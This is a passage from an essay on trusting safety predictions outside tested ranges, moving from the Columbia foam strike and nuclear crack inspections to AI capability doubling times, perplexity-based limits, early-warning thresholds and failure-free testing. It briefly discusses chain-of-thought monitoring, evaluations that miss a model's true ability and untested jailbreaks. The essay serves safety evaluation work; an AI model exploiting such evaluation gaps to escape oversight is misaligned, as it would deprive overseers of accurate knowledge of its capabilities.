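Here p is the depth of penetration, and d and L are the diameter and length of the projectile. V is the part of the projectile's speed directed into the surface, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. K combines a constant fitted to tests with the density of the projectile, which increases the depth, and the strength and density of the tile, which reduce it. For foam of a given shape, density and speed, the predicted depth is proportional to the diameter, so a piece three times as wide should go three times as deep. Only tests with large pieces could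 show whether depth stays proportional to diameter at that size.

Nobody had run such tests because nobody believed that debris so large could hit the shuttle. The calibration tests had fired ice and foam of up to 3 cubic inches at single tiles, although the shuttle carries its tiles in groups. CAIB compared the validated limits with the values used for Columbia:

| Quantity | Validated limits | Columbia analysis |
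|---|---|---|
| Volume | up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4–2.0 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1–20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1–3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 |
| Speed | up to 810 feet per second | about 700 |

The foam was about 400 times the volume of the largest test projectile, or 640 times by the larger of two early size estimates. The engineer who ran the calculation over a weekend had used Crater only twice before and had reservations about applying it to this foam. He did not consult the more experienced analysts at another Boeing site.

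Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the aluminium frame to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this result for two reasons. They regarded Crater as conservative because it had overestimated the depth of the holes in the calibration tests. The equation also leaves out the dense lower layer of each tile, which is much stronger than the fragile material above it.

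The first reason relied on extrapolation, as did the prediction it was meant to correct. Crater had overpredicted damage in tests with projectiles of 3 cubic inches or less, and the engineers had no evidence that it would still do so at 400 times that volume. The second reason is physically sounder, since a stronger layer would reduce the damage, but nobody had measured how much damage it would prevent from a block this size. CAIB concluded that Crater's precision outside its limits is unknown, so its alarming prediction deserved no special trust either. The sensible response was to get a measurement. Photo analysts wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, and Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat protection system, e-mailed a manager to ask whether the crew would inspect it but never got an answer.

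The foam had hit the leading edge, which is made of reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC), a hard composite, not tile. The engineers had a similar formula for RCC, calibrated in 1984 with small cylinders of ice. It predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees. A study of the foam's likely path included one scenario in which it struck the RCC at 21 degrees. Foam is less dense than ice, so the team judged that the panel would survive, without calculating how much difference the density made. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but nobody ran a further analysis, and the team never fully presented its assumptions to the mission's managers.

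After the accident, investigators tested the judgement by firing a block of foam at 777 feet per second at an RCC panel taken from another shuttle. Warwick reported for *Flight International* that the foam made a hole in the panel, and that the damage surprised even the testers. An earlier shot, in which a corner of the block struck first, had only cracked a panel. For this shot, the testers turned the block so that its flat side hit.

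Columbia also carried bolt catchers, which hold the remains of the bolts that release the boosters. According to the findings in Spaceflight Now, NASA had certified them by extrapolating from an analysis of similar but not identical catchers, without testing the hardware that flew. The new case differed in design as well as in size or speed, and a table of numerical limits may not show a difference in design.

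### Testing whether a new case is inside the range

Chemical regulators often have to judge compounds that nobody has tested on animals, so they use models that predict toxicity from chemical structure. In 2004 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted five principles for validating such models. One requires a "defined domain of applicability", so a model's developers must state which chemicals its predictions are reliable for. A reviewer can then reject a prediction for a compound outside that domain, even if the model performs well on average.

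The simplest way to define a domain is to set a lower and upper limit for each variable, as in the table for Crater. These limits are easy to check, and they would have been enough to flag the Columbia foam strike, because the foam's diameter was three times the limit. But they don't catch untested combinations. If a firm tests small pumps in hot rooms and large pumps in cold ones, a large pump in a hot room will fall within the limits for both size and temperature, even though the firm has tested nothing like it.

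Leverage is a measure of how far a new case lies from the centre of the data, and with several variables it takes account of how they vary together. It would therefore flag the large pump in the hot room. With one variable the formula is:

h = 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Sxx

The leverage of a case, h, is the sum of two of the terms under the square root in the prediction interval. A common rule puts a case outside the domain if h is more than three times the average for the cases in the fit. For the five pumps in the straight-line example, that cut-off is 1.2, and the 120-kilowatt pump has a leverage of 8.3. For the 23 shuttle flights, the cut-off is 0.26, and a launch at 31 °F has a leverage of 1.4. Both cases are clearly outside the domain, and the check takes a minute. But the rule can also pass a case outside the measured range. A 60-kilowatt pump has a leverage of 1.1 and passes, although the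 firm has measured nothing above 50 kilowatts.

Leverage also doesn't reveal gaps in the middle of the data. If a firm has measured pumps of 10, 20, 80 and 90 kilowatts, a 50-kilowatt pump has the lowest possible leverage, even though the nearest measurements are 30 kilowatts away. An analyst can find such gaps by computing the distance from the new case to its nearest neighbours in the data. These distances depend on how the variables are scaled, so the analyst has to decide how many degrees of room temperature count as much as one kilowatt. They are also hard to interpret when there are dozens of variables and most are irrelevant to the outcome.

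All these tests use only the variables that someone chose to record. CAIB's tables of limits for Crater omit the orientation of the foam block, which made a large difference to the damage in the RCC tests. The same problem arises in chemistry. Many compounds poison fish in proportion to how readily they dissolve in fat, and a model fitted to those compounds works well for others of the same type. But a compound that also reacts with proteins can be far more poisonous than the model predicts, even if its weight and fat solubility lie in the middle of the data. The domain of a chemical model therefore often includes the mechanism of harm as well as the ranges of measured properties.

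AI developers have no agreed list of variables that define the domain. Model size alone isn't enough, since Wu and Wei's laws for base models failed on instruction-trained models of the same sizes. Training data, computing power, the amount of reinforcement learning and the tools a model can use probably belong on the list too.

### OpenAI's perplexity data and proposed limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay OpenAI published in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a single variable for comparing frontier models. He wants developers to agree on limits tied to this variable, and he disclosed OpenAI's own figures as a first step.

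Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The reported score is the log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token that actually came next, and n is the number of tokens. Lower is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37 percent, and 0.76 means about 47 percent.

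OpenAI measures this on a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The choice makes sense for held-out data. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes an explanation that the codebase is not "out there", so the model cannot have memorised it from the internet. The scores describe base models, before any further training:

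| Log-perplexity | Model | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | later models | major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | a later, unnamed model | "groundbreaking results" on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.7 | not yet reached | further transformative capabilities, kind unknown |

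Developers could not use this table in a safety case to predict what the next model will do. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these capabilities would appear at these values. He admits that he doesn't know what to expect in the 0.68–0.7 window and that OpenAI may not be testing for it. The column of capabilities describes what people noticed after they had built each model, and nobody had written down a forecast to check against a later model. Developers may well be able to predict the next model's perplexity from earlier models, but not what it will be able to do at that perplexity.

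Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to go past a certain level, defined by perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Further limits would follow the first. In a separate statement, OpenAI describes perplexity as its "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposes that the conditions for passing the first threshold focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

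#### Objections to the measure

Scores from different companies are hard to compare because they split text into tokens differently. Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, point out that this creates systematic differences in perplexity. Suppose two models predict a 100-byte passage equally well, and the negative natural logarithms of their probabilities add up to 24 for each. A model that splits the passage into 30 tokens scores 0.80, while one that splits it into 25 scores 0.96. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens gives both about 0.35 bits per byte, the measure Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has suggested reporting. The problem may also affect OpenAI's own curve. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, passes on a concern that the published scores may not correct for the company's change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

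The choice of text also matters. A model trained mostly on code will predict OpenAI's code better than an equally capable model trained mostly on prose, so a company could improve or worsen its score by altering its data mixture. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models trained on. Other companies would also need a shared test set, which becomes harder to keep out of training data once many developers have a copy. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI has admitted to having little held-out data.

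Training after the base model is finished is the most serious problem for the proposal. Mowshowitz reads a graph of OpenAI's own figures as showing that GPT-5.2's base model was only slightly better than GPT-4's, which was almost three years older. In between, OpenAI taught its models to reason at length before answering, which made them far more capable. OpenAI acknowledges that such reasoning doesn't lower perplexity. Someone who used perplexity alone to define a validated range would have placed GPT-5.2 close to GPT-4 and might have accepted GPT-4's safety evidence for it. A limit on perplexity alone would also give developers a reason to put more of their effort into later training, because the gains from it would not count toward the limit.

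Another weakness Pachocki lists is that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the curve must level off at a floor somewhere above zero. Moving from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove about 27 percent of the remaining avoidable error if the floor is at 0.50, and about 64 percent if it is at 0.65. This is the same uncertainty as between curves A and B, and here it affects how large a step the next limit would allow. Google DeepMind researchers also object that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

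#### The case for using it anyway

Most benchmarks can measure only a limited range of ability. GPT-2 would have failed nearly everything on a modern test, and GPT-4 had nearly mastered the tests of GPT-2's time, so neither kind of test can track progress across the whole period. Perplexity can compare all of these models on one scale. It also captures improvements in efficiency, which a limit on computing power would not account for. An employee of METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, made this argument in a personal capacity under the name Tenobrus, though he doubted that perplexity is exactly the right measure. His colleague Ajeya Cotra called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around".

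Comparing models from different companies is difficult but possible. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test set with the same tokeniser and reported 0.819, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Mowshowitz argues that such comparisons can wait, since how each company's own models change over time is already informative.

Perplexity is probably most useful as one of the variables in an applicability domain. If all of a developer's safety evidence comes from models that score 0.76 or worse, a new model at 0.69 is outside the range, and the developer should treat the old evidence as unproven for it. The developer can conclude this without predicting the new model's abilities. The domain would need at least one more variable to cover later training, or the GPT-5.2 problem returns. OpenAI recommends perplexity "alongside other evaluations" but doesn't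 specify which ones.

According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters found that the proposal does not define the monitoring milestone or specify how to measure it or who would verify it. Pachocki has also not set a value for the first limit or a date for agreeing on one.

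## Cases that grow faster than the calibration data suggest

Some dangers grow between inspections, as a crack in a pipe does. Anyone who approves a system until its next inspection is predicting how far the danger will have grown by then. That prediction needs a growth rate, and most measured rates come from slow cases because fast ones are harder to catch in time.

### The inspection calculation

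Suppose the pump firm discovers that cracks can form in its pump casings, and wants to know how long a pump can run between inspections. It starts with the largest crack an inspection could miss. Its ultrasonic test reliably finds cracks at least 4 millimetres deep, so even after a clean result the firm has to assume that a crack of almost 4 millimetres is there. Next it works out the depth at which the casing would fail, which is 14 millimetres. Finally it needs the speed at which cracks deepen. The longest safe interval is then:

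T = (a_f − a_d) / g

where a_f is the depth at failure, a_d is the largest depth the test can miss, and g is the growth per year.

The firm's records show average growth of 1 millimetre a year, so T is (14 − 4) / 1, or ten years. But a crack that grows faster than average could break the casing sooner. If the firm instead uses 2.5 millimetres a year, a rate that only 5 percent of its recorded cracks exceeded, T falls to four years.

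Four years may still be too long for a firm with many pumps. If 40 undetected cracks are growing in its casings, the chance that at least one grows faster than the 5 percent rate is about 87 percent. The risk of a failure is lower, because most of those cracks will start well below 4 millimetres, but the right growth rate to use still depends on the number of cracks. Many operators also inspect more often than T requires, so that a crack missed at one inspection can be found at the next.

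An error in the detection limit can be as serious as an error in the growth rate. If rust on the casings hides cracks up to 9 millimetres deep, the inspection interval should have been two years instead of four. The detection limit also affects estimates of the growth rate. If an inspector finds a 6-millimetre crack where the test found nothing two years earlier, the crack may have grown from zero at 3 millimetres a year, or from almost 4 millimetres at about 1 millimetre a year.

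### Why fast growth is missing from the records

Suppose half of all new cracks grow 1 millimetre a year and the other half grow 10. A slow crack stays detectable for ten years before the casing fails, and a fast one for only one year. If five of each kind become detectable every year, and nobody has yet repaired any, there are about 50 slow cracks and 5 fast ones to find at any time. A single inspection therefore finds ten slow cracks for every fast one. The average growth rate among the cracks it finds is 1.8 millimetres a year, while the average for all new cracks is 5.5.

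If the firm measures only ten of those 55 cracks, chosen at random, it has about a 35 percent chance of missing the fast kind. Its growth records are even worse, because it has to measure a crack twice to know how fast it grows. With inspections every two years, a fast crack found at one inspection will break the casing before the next unless someone repairs it first. Either way, the firm never measures it a second time, so the records contain only slow cracks.

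Statisticians call this length-biased sampling, a familiar problem in cancer screening. *The screening mammography paradox* explains it through a tumour's sojourn time, the period when a mammogram could detect it but the patient has no symptoms. Aggressive tumours grow faster and have shorter sojourn times, so screening is more likely to find slow ones. This makes screening look more effective than it is, because patients with slow tumours tend to live longer anyway. In a simulation described in *Operational research techniques applied throughout cancer care services*, Vieira and colleagues estimated separate doubling times for tumours found by screening and tumours that women found themselves. They concluded that earlier work had overestimated the survival benefit of screening because of this bias.

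The pump firm could make the same comparison between cracks found at inspections and cracks that caused failures between inspections. If it has had no failures yet, it could borrow a method from *An ongoing case-control study to evaluate the NHS breast screening programme*, which describes a plan to test the study's results by assuming two hidden groups of tumours, one more likely to turn up at screening and less likely to kill. The firm could likewise assume that some cracks grow fast and work out how short the inspection interval would have to be to catch them.

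Repeated screening reduces the bias. According to *Histopathologic indicators of breast cancer biology*, theory predicts that the bias is greatest at the first round and may almost disappear by the third if the rounds are close together. The study's data did not show the expected shift towards aggressive cancers in later rounds. The paper suggests this may be because the interval was too long for the fastest tumours and because most of the later cancers came from the second round. This is awkward for an inspector, who needs some idea of how fast the growth is to choose an interval short enough to measure it.

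Inspecting more often isn't always the best use of effort. *Recovery of the breast screening programme following pandemic-related delays* modelled fast-growing tumours with an average sojourn time of two and a half years. Screening 62 percent of women every four years found 75 of these cancers per 10,000 women invited, compared with 54 when 46 percent attended every three years. An operator that inspects only a sample of its pumps might also do better to inspect more of them, but this would not help with cracks that go from detectable to dangerous in a few months.

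### Indian Point 2

Nuclear operators use a version of the inspection calculation for steam generator tubes, the thin tubes that failed at San Onofre. *Indian Point 2 Steam Generator Tube Failure Lessons-Learned Report* (Newberry, Donoghue and colleagues, 2000) describes its two parts. In condition monitoring, the operator checks whether the tubes were still strong enough at the end of the last run. In an operational assessment, the operator predicts whether they will stay strong enough until the next inspection, which determines how long the plant may run. The prediction has to cover cracks that the inspection missed. Tubes must keep a threefold margin against bursting in normal full-power operation.

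On 15 February 2000, a tube at the Indian Point 2 plant in New York State cracked through and leaked about 150 gallons of reactor water a minute into the steam side. The operator, Consolidated Edison (Con Ed), shut the reactor down safely, and the small release of radiation was well within the legal limits.

Con Ed had last inspected the tubes in 1997, using a probe that detects flaws by their effect on electric currents in the metal. A special NRC inspection (2000) later identified three warnings in the results. Con Ed found its first stress corrosion crack at the top of a tight U-shaped bend, in a tube of the same type as the one that would fail. For the first time, probes also got stuck in 19 tubes with similarly tight bends. Corrosion of the support plates was squeezing these tubes, which can also increase the stress at the top of the bend. Copper and other deposits also made the signals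 noisy enough to hide cracks. Con Ed plugged the cracked tube and the 19 squeezed ones but did not look harder for similar cracks elsewhere, and at least four cracked tubes stayed in service.

The plant's rules required it to plug any tube with a flaw more than 40 percent of the way through the wall. In May 1997, the month before Con Ed finished the inspection, the NRC warned operators that nobody had shown the test could find U-bend cracks before they were 40 to 50 percent through. After the failure, analysts re-examined the 1997 signals and estimated that the crack in the failed tube had already been 63 to 71 percent through the wall on average, and 92 percent at its deepest point. An operational assessment that started from a crack of that size could not have justified a long run at any plausible growth rate.

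Con Ed carried out an operational assessment in 1997, for practice, but was not required to submit it. The NRC learned of its reasoning about growth only in 1999, after the company had asked to postpone the next inspection and the NRC asked what growth rate it had assumed for each kind of damage. For cracks in the U-bends, Con Ed answered that growth would be "minimal", because the crack it had found was the first of its kind in about 23 years of operation. The NRC's research office later pointed out that a first crack suggests the opposite. Stress corrosion cracks take a long time to start, but once they have started, more tend to appear and they grow faster.

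Con Ed's other growth data measured wear, which is weak evidence about cracks caused by corrosion. In its request, the company compared 21 marks of wear across several inspections. Six had deepened, four had become shallower, seven had not changed and four had disappeared, so it saw no appreciable trend. Con Ed could not measure a growth rate for the U-bend crack because it had plugged the tube as soon as it found the crack. Plugging the tube was safe, but it illustrates why operators have so few measurements of dangerous growth.

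The forecast number of U-bend cracks had also been too low. In 1995, a contractor's best estimate was that none would appear during the plant's licensed life. After the 1997 discovery, the estimate rose to about one per inspection, but the 2000 inspection found seven, besides the tube that had failed. Four of the seven showed up only with a new high-frequency probe, so part of the apparent increase came from better detection.

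Growth was probably not the main cause of the failure. Newberry and colleagues report that re-analysis of the 1997 signals did not show growth to be a prime contributor, and they traced the problem to the quality of the 1997 inspection. Con Ed called the growth since then moderate. The postponement probably made no difference either, because the plant had been shut for ten months and the tube failed within the normal 24 months of running time. The NRC had granted the postponement without relying on Con Ed's claim about growth, but it had assumed that the 1997 inspection was sound, which was also wrong.

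The experts consulted disagreed about whether an analyst could reasonably have spotted the crack in 1997. The NRC still held Con Ed responsible for not adapting its inspection to the noise and the other warnings. Con Ed argued for a less serious rating, but the NRC's *Final Significance Determination for a Red Finding and Notice of Violation* (2000) kept the finding at red, the most serious of four levels. By then, Con Ed had decided to replace the steam generators.

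### Hunterston B

At Hunterston B in Scotland, inspectors found more cracked graphite bricks than the operator's model had predicted. Each of the station's two gas-cooled reactors had a core of about 3,000 of these bricks, which form channels for the fuel and the control rods. Radiation shrinks the graphite over the years until some bricks crack. If enough crack, the channels could distort and stop the control rods from dropping in to shut down the reactor, especially during an earthquake.

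Before inspecting Reactor 3 in March 2018, the operator, EDF, wrote down what it would do for each possible result. *Return to service safety case for Reactor 4 following core inspection results* (2019), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives the rules. Results within expectations would allow the reactor to restart for a set period, and somewhat worse results would shorten that period. More than 13 newly cracked bricks would require a new safety case. EDF found 25, of which 14 had cracked in the expected way. The other 11 had cracked because an opening crack in a neighbouring brick had put them under strain, and EDF's prediction method had not properly accounted for these induced cracks.

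EDF's *Hunterston B Update* (2018) reported that new cracks were appearing "at a slightly higher rate than modelled". This was a mild description, because the count was almost twice the number that required a new safety case. EDF said that the reactor could have restarted, but kept it shut while it revised the case. Further inspections that summer of 38 channels near known cracks found 70 cracked bricks. One brick that was whole in March had cracked during the shutdown.

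The approved safety case allowed 350 cracked bricks in a reactor. EDF calculated from its 2018 inspections, with 99.9 percent confidence, that Reactor 3 had no more than 505 and the less heavily used Reactor 4 no more than 319. The Ferret's *Safety fears as Hunterston’s cracked nuclear reactors start to crumble* gives an estimate of 377 for Reactor 3. EDF then proposed doubling the limit to 700, and ONR accepted this for Reactor 4 in 2019.

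The limit of 350 was the amount of damage EDF had justified so far, not the point at which control rods would jam, so doubling it as the reactor got close is less suspicious than it looks. To support the new limit, EDF improved its earthquake simulations and showed that the rods could still enter with 1,331 cracked bricks. The forecast of future cracking was the weaker part of the case, because earlier forecasts had been wrong. ONR acknowledged this weakness and approved only four months of running.

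The short period also kept Reactor 4 behind Reactor 3 in age. EDF could therefore use measurements from Reactor 3 to check what Reactor 4 would probably look like at the end of the four months, which made the extrapolation much shorter. The comparison was imperfect because Reactor 4 had a group of bricks prone to early shrinkage, and for some types of crack EDF's forecasts for it were worse than the current state of Reactor 3.

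EDF also had to predict how fast cracks would widen, and it had little data, as length bias would lead us to expect. Only about ten cracks had been measured at two inspections. They had widened by an average of about 2.7 millimetres per terawatt-day, a unit of energy output that corresponds to roughly two years of operation. EDF used 3.65 in its simulation to be cautious, though calculations for a brick with no neighbours to hold it in place gave 7 to 12. The simulation's middle estimate was that three bricks in Reactor 4 would have cracks wider than 12 millimetres after four months. At 99.9 percent confidence, the figure was 21, well below the proposed allowance of 100.

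The revised model did better at the next check. It predicted 24 cracked bricks in a representative sample of Reactor 4's channels, and EDF found 18. ONR attributed the agreement mainly to the corrections EDF had made after inspecting Reactor 3. The agreement is therefore encouraging evidence that the model works for a similar, younger reactor, but weak evidence that it can predict damage worse than anyone had yet seen.

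ONR later allowed Reactor 3 to run for about six months. In the safety case for that run, EDF no longer set an allowance for cracked bricks but kept the higher damage level that its analysis had found tolerable. ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7799* (2021) granted each reactor a final period of about six months, provided that inspections that spring raised no concerns. EDF planned to begin removing the fuel by January 2022. By then inspectors had still not found any bricks split into three or more pieces, although the forecasts had allowed for them.

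Cracks have also been hard to predict at Torness, another Scottish station. The Ferret reports that in June 2024 ONR found "shortfalls" in the forecasts for Torness and questioned EDF's ability to predict the future state of the core. ONR let the reactor keep running because it judged the risks tolerable.

### Doubling times for AI capabilities

To apply the inspection calculation to AI, a developer replaces crack depth with a measure of dangerous capability. The depth at failure becomes the red line, and the largest crack that a test could miss becomes the ability that an evaluation failed to bring out. Growth works differently, because many AI measures multiply over time instead of rising by a fixed amount each year. The interval is then:

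T = D · log₂(R / M)

where D is the doubling time, R is the red line and M is the highest level the model could really have reached at the last test.

METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of this kind, is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Over the whole period from 2019, it was between six and seven months. The long series includes years of slower progress, so using it for the next six months would be like using the pump firm's average crack. A shorter series is more relevant if progress has sped up, but it contains fewer models and so is more sensitive to chance.

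The UK's AISI estimated a figure between these, 4.2 months, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). It used a stricter version of METR's measure, which requires a model to succeed 80 percent of the time. On AISI's own cybersecurity tasks, recent models did better than the earlier trend predicted.

METR also revised its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent cut removes about a third of one doubling, out of roughly eight since the start of 2024, so it would lengthen the 89-day doubling time only slightly. A more serious limit is that METR's tests have too few tasks hard enough for the newest models. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR can therefore tell that the newest models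 are past that point but not how far past, which makes it hard to know whether growth is still accelerating.

The time horizon mostly reflects software work and does not measure harm. Nobody knows whether the ability to help with a biological weapon doubles at the same rate. Length bias, the over-representation of slowly improving capabilities in the calibration data, may add to the problem. Developers can test such a capability over many generations of models and fit a good trend line, but they have almost no data on one that goes from useless to dangerous between two releases.

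### Early-warning thresholds and testing intervals

Several developers have dealt with growth between tests by setting an early-warning threshold, a score far enough below the red line that a model which stays under it should not cross the red line before the next test. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) called for early-warning evaluations each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) rose sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) set the testing interval at a fourfold rise in effective compute or three months. The October 2024 version extended the three months to six, and Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026.

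An interval based on compute has the advantage of getting shorter in calendar time when a developer scales up faster. The calendar limit covers improvements that need little extra compute, such as better prompting and tools. But a fixed six-month interval, which some AI rules also use for reviews, allows very different amounts of growth depending on the doubling time.

Suppose a developer sets its red line at 100 on some measure and its early-warning threshold at 40. A model scores 38, so the developer takes no action and schedules the next test for six months later. The last column is for the case where the evaluation brought out only 70 percent of the model's real ability, which would make its true level about 54.

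| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Time from 38 to the red line | Time if the true level was 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8-fold | 9.8 months | 6.2 months |
| 4 months | 2.8-fold | 5.6 months | 3.5 months |
| 89 days | 4.1-fold | 4.1 months | 2.6 months |

If the doubling time is seven months, this model stays below the red line until the next test even with the weak evaluation, but only by a few days. A model that scored just under 40 would cross the line before the test, because its true level would be about 57 and it would reach 100 after about 5.6 months. If the doubling time is four months, the developer's models cross the red line before the next test even if the evaluation was perfect. A developer that set the threshold when progress was slower would therefore need to notice that the doubling time had changed and lower the threshold.

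The developer also needs time to act on the result. If it takes two months to analyse a test and strengthen the safeguards, the margin has to cover eight months of growth. With the same weak evaluation, the threshold would have to be about 32 at a doubling time of seven months, 18 at four months and 11 at 89 days. Thresholds that low would trigger many warnings about models that are far from dangerous, and people may start to ignore the warnings. Testing every three months instead would allow a threshold of about 29 at a doubling time of four months.

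These figures are based on smooth growth, but AI capabilities often improve in jumps when a developer finishes training a new model. Six months of expected growth could arrive in one release, a week after a scheduled test. So a developer should test every substantially new model before using it, regardless of the schedule, and keep testing models already in use at the fixed interval.

Unlike the owner of a cracked tube, an AI developer can stop most of the growth. If it calculates that the margin will run out before the next test, it can bring the test forward or delay the next training run until it has the result.

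## Rare events and harms that were never measured

The pump firm had cracks to measure, but a developer arguing that its model will not help anyone commit mass murder usually has no such events on record, only many tests in which nothing went wrong. Those tests support a weaker safety claim than many people expect.

### What a run without failures can establish

Suppose every query has the same probability p of causing a failure, and the queries are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n queries is then (1 − p)^n. To find an upper limit on p, set this chance to 5 percent:

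(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a test of n trials would have more than a 95 percent chance of producing at least one failure. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

A developer that sees no failures in 10,000 test queries can claim, with 95 percent confidence, a failure rate below 0.0003. But if users send 10 million queries, a rate just under that limit would mean about 3,000 failures. The true number may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't show it. To lower the limit to one expected failure in 10 million queries, the developer would need 30 million test queries without a failure.

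The calculation assumes that the queries are independent, but in test sets they often aren't. If the 10,000 queries are really 500 requests, each reworded 20 times, and the rewordings nearly always get the same result, the developer has closer to 500 trials. The limit is then about 0.006, which is 20 times higher.

The test queries must also be representative of real use. Suppose 1 percent of real queries contain a jailbreak unknown to the testers, and it works every time. The testers see no failures, but the true failure rate is 0.01, about 33 times the supposed limit. Testing more queries of the same kind would lower the limit without making it more accurate.

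OpenAI has tried to make its tests more representative by using real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take de-identified conversations from an earlier deployment and have the new model write the next response. These conversations represent ordinary use better than invented prompts do, though people may use a more capable model for things they never asked of the old one. The method is also still limited by sample size. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that it loses resolution once the behaviour is rare enough.

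### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Two papers from 1993 explored what these limits mean for software that people's lives depend on. In one, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system allowed one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours between failures, so a tester with one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years. By the 3/n rule, supporting the claim at 95 percent confidence would take three times as long.

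Programmers usually fix the faults they find, so Butler and Finelli also considered models of reliability growth, which extrapolate from the improvement seen so far. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. A straight line fitted the logarithms of the six probabilities fairly well. At ten inputs a second, the mission requirement is about 3 failures per million billion inputs, and the line reached that level after 23 fixes. Even if the extrapolation were perfect, the testing would be infeasible, because finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, this figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The extrapolation also assumes that a line through six points stays straight while the failure rate falls by a further factor of almost 300 billion.

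*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why reliability improves more slowly as testing and fixing continue. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, and fixing them improves reliability a lot. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing them makes less difference. Data from some large systems suggested that about a third of the faults would each cause an error only once in 5,000 years of running. In tests of a command and control system, reaching the 40th failure took 22 times the estimated mean time to failure. Reaching the 130th took 70 times that estimate, which had itself grown almost fourfold.

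A repair can also introduce a new and possibly worse fault, and only a long period of running without failure can rule this out. Littlewood and Strigini add that software often fails because of an unusual combination of inputs, not because some measurable stress gets too high. The pump firm could leave a margin below a known temperature, but a programmer can't leave a similar margin around an unknown combination of inputs.

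Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, at a rate of one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. An aircraft has many critical systems, so a requirement this strict is reasonable even though nobody can verify it by testing. The same applies to the one-in-ten-million-per-year limit in the AI safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues. To support that limit by observation alone, the developer would need 30 million years of operation without such an event.

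Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can try an input every tenth of a second, 16 days of testing can cover the required operating time. The exception doesn't apply to a popular AI model, because its users send far more queries than its testers can.

### Combining a clean test with earlier evidence

Both papers are about what testing can show, but an assessor normally also knows other things about a system. Bayesian statistics can combine that knowledge with the test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which is more detail than anyone can justify. Treating all failure rates as equally likely makes the calculation of little help. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it gives only a 50% chance of getting through the next 1,000 hours without one.

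Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The assessor supplies one number, θ, for how confident they were before the test that the failure rate is no higher than some very low value ε. That confidence could come from a mathematical proof, the quality of the development process or the record of similar systems. The method then assumes the least favourable probabilities consistent with this number. If r is the highest failure rate the safety case allows, all of θ sits exactly at ε, and the rest sits just above r, where an unacceptable system is hardest to catch. After n tests without a failure, the confidence C that the rate is no higher than r is at least:

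C = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − r)^n]

The table gives the number of failure-free tests needed for 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is 0.0003 or lower, with ε set to zero. This confidence differs slightly in meaning from the confidence in the 3/n rule, but the 10,000 tests that rule requires are a useful comparison.

| Confidence before testing (θ) | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
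| 20% | 14,400 |
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 80% | 5,200 |
| 90% | 2,500 |

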